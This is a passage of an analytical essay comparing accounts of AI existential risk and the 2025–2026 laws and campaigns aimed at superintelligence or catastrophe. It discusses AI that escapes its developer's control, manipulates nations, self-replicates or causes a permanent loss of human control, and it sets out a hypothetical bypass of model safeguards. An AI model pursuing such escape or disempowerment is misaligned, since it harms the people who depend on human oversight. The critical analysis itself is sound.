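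Retired people are a possible counterexample to the theory. They do little paid work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote. This suggests that voting can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But workers also support pensions because they expect to retire themselves. And a government would struggle to take the vote from people whose children serve in its army and keep its power stations running. A society that needed hardly anyone's work would have neither safeguard. No democracy has been in that position, so the argument relies on a reasonable guess about what institutions would do.

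### AI below human level

The arguments in two other papers seem at first to depend on less capable AI. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that AI could conceivably lead to human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. They use the concept of "prepotence" instead of superintelligence. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people couldn't stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to.

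They argue that most such changes would kill us. People need air, water, food and temperatures within narrow limits, while machines can work on the seabed or on Mars. An unstoppable process that took no account of human needs would probably make the planet uninhabitable sooner or later. This is convincing if the process really is unstoppable, so the argument depends on what kind of AI could start one. Critch and Krueger suggest three abilities that might be enough:

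- **Technological autonomy.** The AI does better research and engineering than the world's top experts combined. It may fail at other things, but this is still an extraordinary standard, and hardly "below human level" in the ordinary sense.
- **Replication speed.** Machines copy themselves and use up resources faster than people can respond, as a virus can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself. This requires the least intelligence, but computers can't yet build factories and mines without people.
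- **Social acumen.** The AI persuades nations to give up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger point out that one man's speeches did much to bring about the Holocaust. But other countries defeated him, so he wasn't prepotent by their own definition.

Critch and Krueger say that the AI of 2020 was too limited to be an existential risk. Their argument shows that a machine could be dangerous without being good at everything, but the abilities that would make it unstoppable are either superhuman or physical ones that no machine has.

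Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, consider software that already existed, such as facial recognition and the programs that select what people see on social media. They call it a "risk factor", meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe from another cause more likely or makes people less able to respond to one, but they don't claim that it could end civilisation by itself.

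Competition over AI might raise tensions between nuclear powers, for example, or tempt developers of a future AGI to neglect safety. Social media might spread false claims about vaccines during a pandemic, or divide voters so deeply that parliaments can't act on climate change. AI surveillance is a more direct route, because it might help a repressive world government stay in power permanently, which would itself count as an existential catastrophe.

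All this is plausible, and none of it requires better AI. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how large any of these effects is, and they deliberately leave out most of the ways AI might reduce the same risks. The effects could be small. If the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war this century were 1%, and AI increased it by a tenth, AI would add 0.1 percentage points. In their climate example, they cite an estimate that training one language model released 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing, but people release tens of billions of tonnes every year.

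The five accounts therefore assume very different machines:

| Account | AI it assumes | Superintelligence needed? | Outcome it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Software that existed in 2022 | No | A higher chance of disasters with other causes |
| Kasirzadeh | AI that has replaced a large share of workers, and agents that can attack infrastructure | No | A global catastrophe |
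| Kulveit and colleagues | AI that can replace people at nearly all the work institutions depend on | No, but something close to AGI | A lasting loss of human influence |
| Critch and Krueger | AI that is unstoppable because of one or a few abilities | No, though the abilities may be superhuman | Extinction, if such AI is possible |
| Christiano | AI agents throughout the economy that people can't understand or outwit | Possibly not at first, but it would soon follow | A permanent loss of control |

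### Whether people would notice and turn back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that slide towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He says both accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse, whereas people who feel threatened by a technology organise, strike, vote and pass laws. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

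This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh. The citizens in her scenario do resist surveillance, and she allows for partial recoveries, although the trend is downward. But Jedlička is right that neither account explains why opposition would keep failing. He adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause serious conflict before the AI arrives. This possibility makes a quiet loss of human influence less likely, but it does not necessarily make the future safer.

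The events of 2026 support Jedlička up to a point, since California sued OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. But the attack was dramatic and had an identifiable victim. An employer that replaces a few more people each year, or a ministry that increasingly follows its software's advice, gives nobody an obvious occasion to object. Christiano also points out that people who deal well with small failures may never get the medium-sized disaster that would make them take the larger danger seriously.

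Noticing the problem would help only if people could still reverse the damage. Critch and Krueger mention the protection of the ozone layer as an encouraging precedent. Scientists discovered in 1973 that certain industrial gases damage the layer, and governments agreed to ban them in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. But manufacturers could replace those gases without giving up refrigerators. A country that stopped using AI after AI had taken over most of its work would lose much of its wealth, and perhaps its ability to defend itself. The summary of the debate on Christiano's essay compares this to a more extreme version of Amish life.

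Another researcher, Carl Shulman, argues in the comments on Christiano's essay that a world only partly under human control wouldn't last. He expects that people with fairly well aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the harm, including manipulation by social media. If they had lost the power to do that, he thinks they would soon lose nearly all control. This is a strong objection to the idea of a decline that lasts for generations. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because a company with perfectly obedient AI may not want to undo an arrangement that makes it rich.

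Accounts like these are also hard to test. Kasirzadeh's scenario fits a world in which people are becoming poorer, and Christiano's fits one in which they are becoming richer. Kulveit and colleagues' *Position* is a conference paper that defends a view rather than reporting an experiment. Kasirzadeh responds to the complaint that her model is too complex to be useful for prediction by saying that complexity makes it more realistic. That doesn't answer the complaint, since a realistic story can still fit any outcome. Her proposals to simulate the process and to monitor society for critical thresholds are more helpful, but researchers would have to name those thresholds in advance.

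Researchers could test parts of the argument before any collapse. They could check whether governments pay less attention to voters as taxes on wages supply less of their revenue. They could also compare the results that automated agencies report with independent surveys, and measure how often organisations take work back from AI after it performs badly. If organisations usually do, a gradual loss of human influence is less likely. So far AI has replaced too few people for these tests to be decisive, since only about a fifth of American firms were using it in 2026.

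The hardest question for these accounts is whether a true point of no return needs very capable AI after all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, addresses part of it. The paper describes a "capability-control gap":

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things that have serious consequences, and C_control is the ability of people and institutions to understand, restrain and stop those systems. The paper argues that control can be inadequate even if AI doesn't surpass people in every field. More limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

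That claim holds up, and the incidents of 2026 are good evidence for it, but inadequate control falls far short of permanent disempowerment. The equation adds little because, as the paper concedes, neither quantity has agreed units. The paper also warns that failed oversight doesn't explain how an outcome becomes permanent. People have clearly begun to hand over important decisions, but to establish gradual disempowerment, someone would also have to show that people had lost real influence as a result and had no realistic way to regain it, and neither of these has clearly begun.

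Critch and Krueger mention, but don't explore, AI that would lead humanity to extinction along a path where people could have saved themselves at every point but never did. Such an AI could be much less capable than one that nobody could stop, which would probably have to be superhuman at something important. It would need only to be useful enough that nobody wanted to be the first to give it up. Countries might each keep using it because they feared their rivals, for instance. The loss of human influence would then last only as long as people failed to cooperate, and even a very long failure might one day end.

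## Laws and campaigns: superintelligence or catastrophe as the target

Countries could give up a dangerous kind of AI together only if they agreed on what to give up. Some campaigners and legislators want to prohibit superintelligence before anyone builds it. Others have written laws that cover harms such as more than fifty deaths in one incident, whether or not the AI involved is smarter than people.

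### Prohibiting a machine

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared in October 2025 and has more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. They include Bengio, Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI.

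The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. It gives reasons for the prohibition ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to extinction, but the prohibition covers only superintelligence. A model far below that level could put millions of people out of work.

Such a prohibition is also difficult to apply, because developers discover a model's abilities only after training it. The ban therefore has to stop them at some model weaker than superintelligence, but the Statement is only a sentence long and doesn't specify which.

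In September 2026, the idea became much more prominent when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Hubinger supported him with his own estimate of over 10%, which Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight was "not unreasonable", according to Prospect. This added nothing to Bostrom's 2014 argument. Coxon and Hubinger know how carefully their employers work, so their alarm is some evidence about that. It is much weaker evidence for any particular probability of extinction, because working at a laboratory doesn't give anyone a track record from which to calculate one.

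Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Sanders' office had announced the bill on 3 September, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a few days before Coxon's resignation became news. The warnings therefore didn't prompt the bill, but they probably helped it find supporters inside the industry. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

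The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill as announced, included AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That would cover AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that it covered the chatbots of 2026. When they introduced the bill, the AI had to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to the release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This is still less demanding than Bostrom's "virtually all domains".

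Both versions include an alternative test of whether the AI has the capabilities to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. This test doesn't mention intelligence, and Carlsmith's strategically brilliant but uneven systems could meet it, so even the bill with "superintelligence" in its title doesn't depend on superintelligence. The test fits the danger better than a comparison with human abilities does, but it would be very hard to apply, because a regulator can't safely let a model try to overthrow a government to find out whether it can.

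Perhaps for that reason, the bill adds other measures to the ban. It would pause all advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy their most advanced systems. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

When Wang announced in November that superintelligence was arriving, Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari again demanded a ban. Wang wanted the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path, but he hadn't asked for a ban. The statistician Will Fithian objected that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it slow down, according to Common Dreams. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have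 to reintroduce it.

### Counting deaths and damage

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest general-purpose models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

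- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

None of these risks requires superintelligence. Large developers can still build whatever they like, but they must publish their plans for managing the risks, follow those plans and report serious incidents to the state.

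New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without setting a minimum number of deaths. The risk comes from the most capable general-purpose models and includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if that harm can spread widely. Developers must test for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The EU definition could cover some of the slow damage that Kasirzadeh describes. California's can't easily cover it, because a gradual loss of human influence may never produce a single incident with 50 victims.

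These laws still depend partly on ability. California's applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. A small program that only designed viruses, the kind of "savant" software that worries Sotos, would probably fall outside all three laws.

### An accord named after superintelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangers such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models don't hack other systems. An internal team will check these controls, an outside auditor will assess them, and a board committee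 will oversee the process.

All of this concerns systems that already exist, and the promise about hacking seems to be a response to the summer's break-ins. The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, specifies no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own examiner, which need not be one of the rival laboratories Musk had proposed.

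The name comes from an executive order that Trump signed the same day, telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the two terms mean the same thing for now. The existing legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so the US government's official use of "super intelligence" includes ordinary spam filters.

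The confusion has already affected the debate. Trump told the United Nations that "We will only encourage superintelligence", and Casar replied that experts were warning it could kill countless people, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Trump was apparently praising AI in general, while Casar meant a machine that nobody has built. The order requires officials to propose a new legal definition by late November, but only Congress can adopt it.

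### One attack under six texts

Suppose a criminal bypasses the safeguards of a leading 2026 model and uses it to disable hospital systems in several cities, killing 200 people. A large American company sells the model in Europe and trained it with enough computing power for all three laws to apply.

| Text | Would it cover this attack? | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | Nothing, since the model isn't superintelligent |
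| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not through the ban, but probably through its other provisions | A pause on new models, and federal supervision of the removal of dangerous capabilities |
| SB 53 | Only if the model acted largely on its own | Published precautions and an incident report |
| RAISE Act | Probably as in California, but only from 2027 | Similar duties |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Testing, reduction of the risk and an incident report |
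| White House Accord | Yes | Monitoring and audits, if the company keeps its promise |

Whether the attack fits the definition in California's SB 53 depends on how much of the work the criminal did. It would fit if he gave an agent a goal and left it alone, but probably not if he chose every target and approved every step, even with the same model and the same 200 deaths. The law has no such condition for biological weapons, where expert-level help to a human attacker is enough. SB 53 never mentions superintelligence, but its cyberattack rule is still aimed at machines that act by themselves rather than at people who use them.

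Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can fairly reply that they never meant it to stop criminals from using chatbots. The laws have the opposite gap, because a company could publish its precautions under SB 53, follow them carefully and still build a superintelligence. Requiring companies to report an incident within a fixed number of days would not help if the incident killed everyone. Anyone worried about both dangers would therefore want both a ban and laws like SB 53.

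### Whether superintelligence is a distraction

Critics have long argued that focusing on extinction draws attention away from everything else. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 Nature's editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The essay in Prospect makes the same complaint about the reaction to Coxon. It lists current harms, including stolen intellectual property, lost jobs and the power of the AI companies, and quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" will neglect existing technology.

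The essay also argues that talk of doom flatters the industry, because boosters and doomers both say its products are powerful. The linguist Emily Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", and wants many kinds of expertise to counter the companies' power. She is right that building AI doesn't make someone an authority on how societies, laws or economies will respond to it. But her objection is about whom journalists should listen to, and doesn't settle whether Coxon is correct.

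Flattery explains some people's motives much better than others'. It doesn't easily explain why employees would endorse a bill that could dissolve their employer. Trump's decision to rename AI "super intelligence" is a better example. He said the new term "sounds much better", and he uses it as praise, without the warning it used to carry. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes the change as part of an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image.

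Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harm need to show that it causes the effects they blame on it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether such talk drives hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rush to build more AI then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in investment, that wouldn't show that it led anyone to neglect present harms.

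### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were in the United States. Some read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated AI's capabilities, the likelihood of various outcomes or the size of their impact.

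| Effect of the existential-risk headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Perceived likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
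| Perceived impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The corrections allow for the 69 hypotheses, since some would seem to succeed by chance. Only the drop of 0.42 points looks like distraction, and it didn't recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants also consistently thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. As *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out, Hoes announced the result with a reference to "sci-fi doom", so she was evidently not an advocate of the extinction argument.

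This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, or of the much more intense coverage of September 2026. More importantly, a participant can raise the scores of two dangers at once, but a parliament that spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on another, and a charity can't spend the same money twice. Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not the attention of legislators or funders, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats agenda-setting and funding as open questions. Researchers could study these by comparing hearings, staff and grants before and after a wave of warnings.

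### Shared measures and a conflict

Legislators don't always have to choose between the two targets, because one measure can serve both. Outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection would help against criminals using chatbots and against AI systems slipping out of control, as would much of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Sanders used both kinds of fear to justify his earlier bill to halt data centre construction, introduced in March 2026. According to *Section by Section* (2026), the bill's findings quote Musk's "summoning the demon" next to his prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs.

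The two concerns conflict over who may build advanced AI. If every new model needed federal approval after long and expensive tests, Google and OpenAI could afford to wait, while a university or a small company might have to give up. Someone who mainly fears superintelligence might welcome this, because regulators would have fewer laboratories to watch. Someone who mainly fears the power of a few companies would see the rule as protecting those companies from competition. Exempting smaller models would reduce the conflict, but a newcomer would eventually need a large model to challenge the leaders.

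They can also conflict over timing. According to the legal scholar Paul Ohm's review of their work for Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that laws written now against the dangers of AGI would aim at the wrong targets, much as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have planned for electricity. Their objection doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, where legislators can see what they are regulating. People who expect no second chance after the first failure can reply that if legislators wait for a clear view of superintelligence, somebody will already have built it. Ohm thinks people can and should already tackle one root cause of any runaway harm from AGI, which is that a small number of investors will profit from it.
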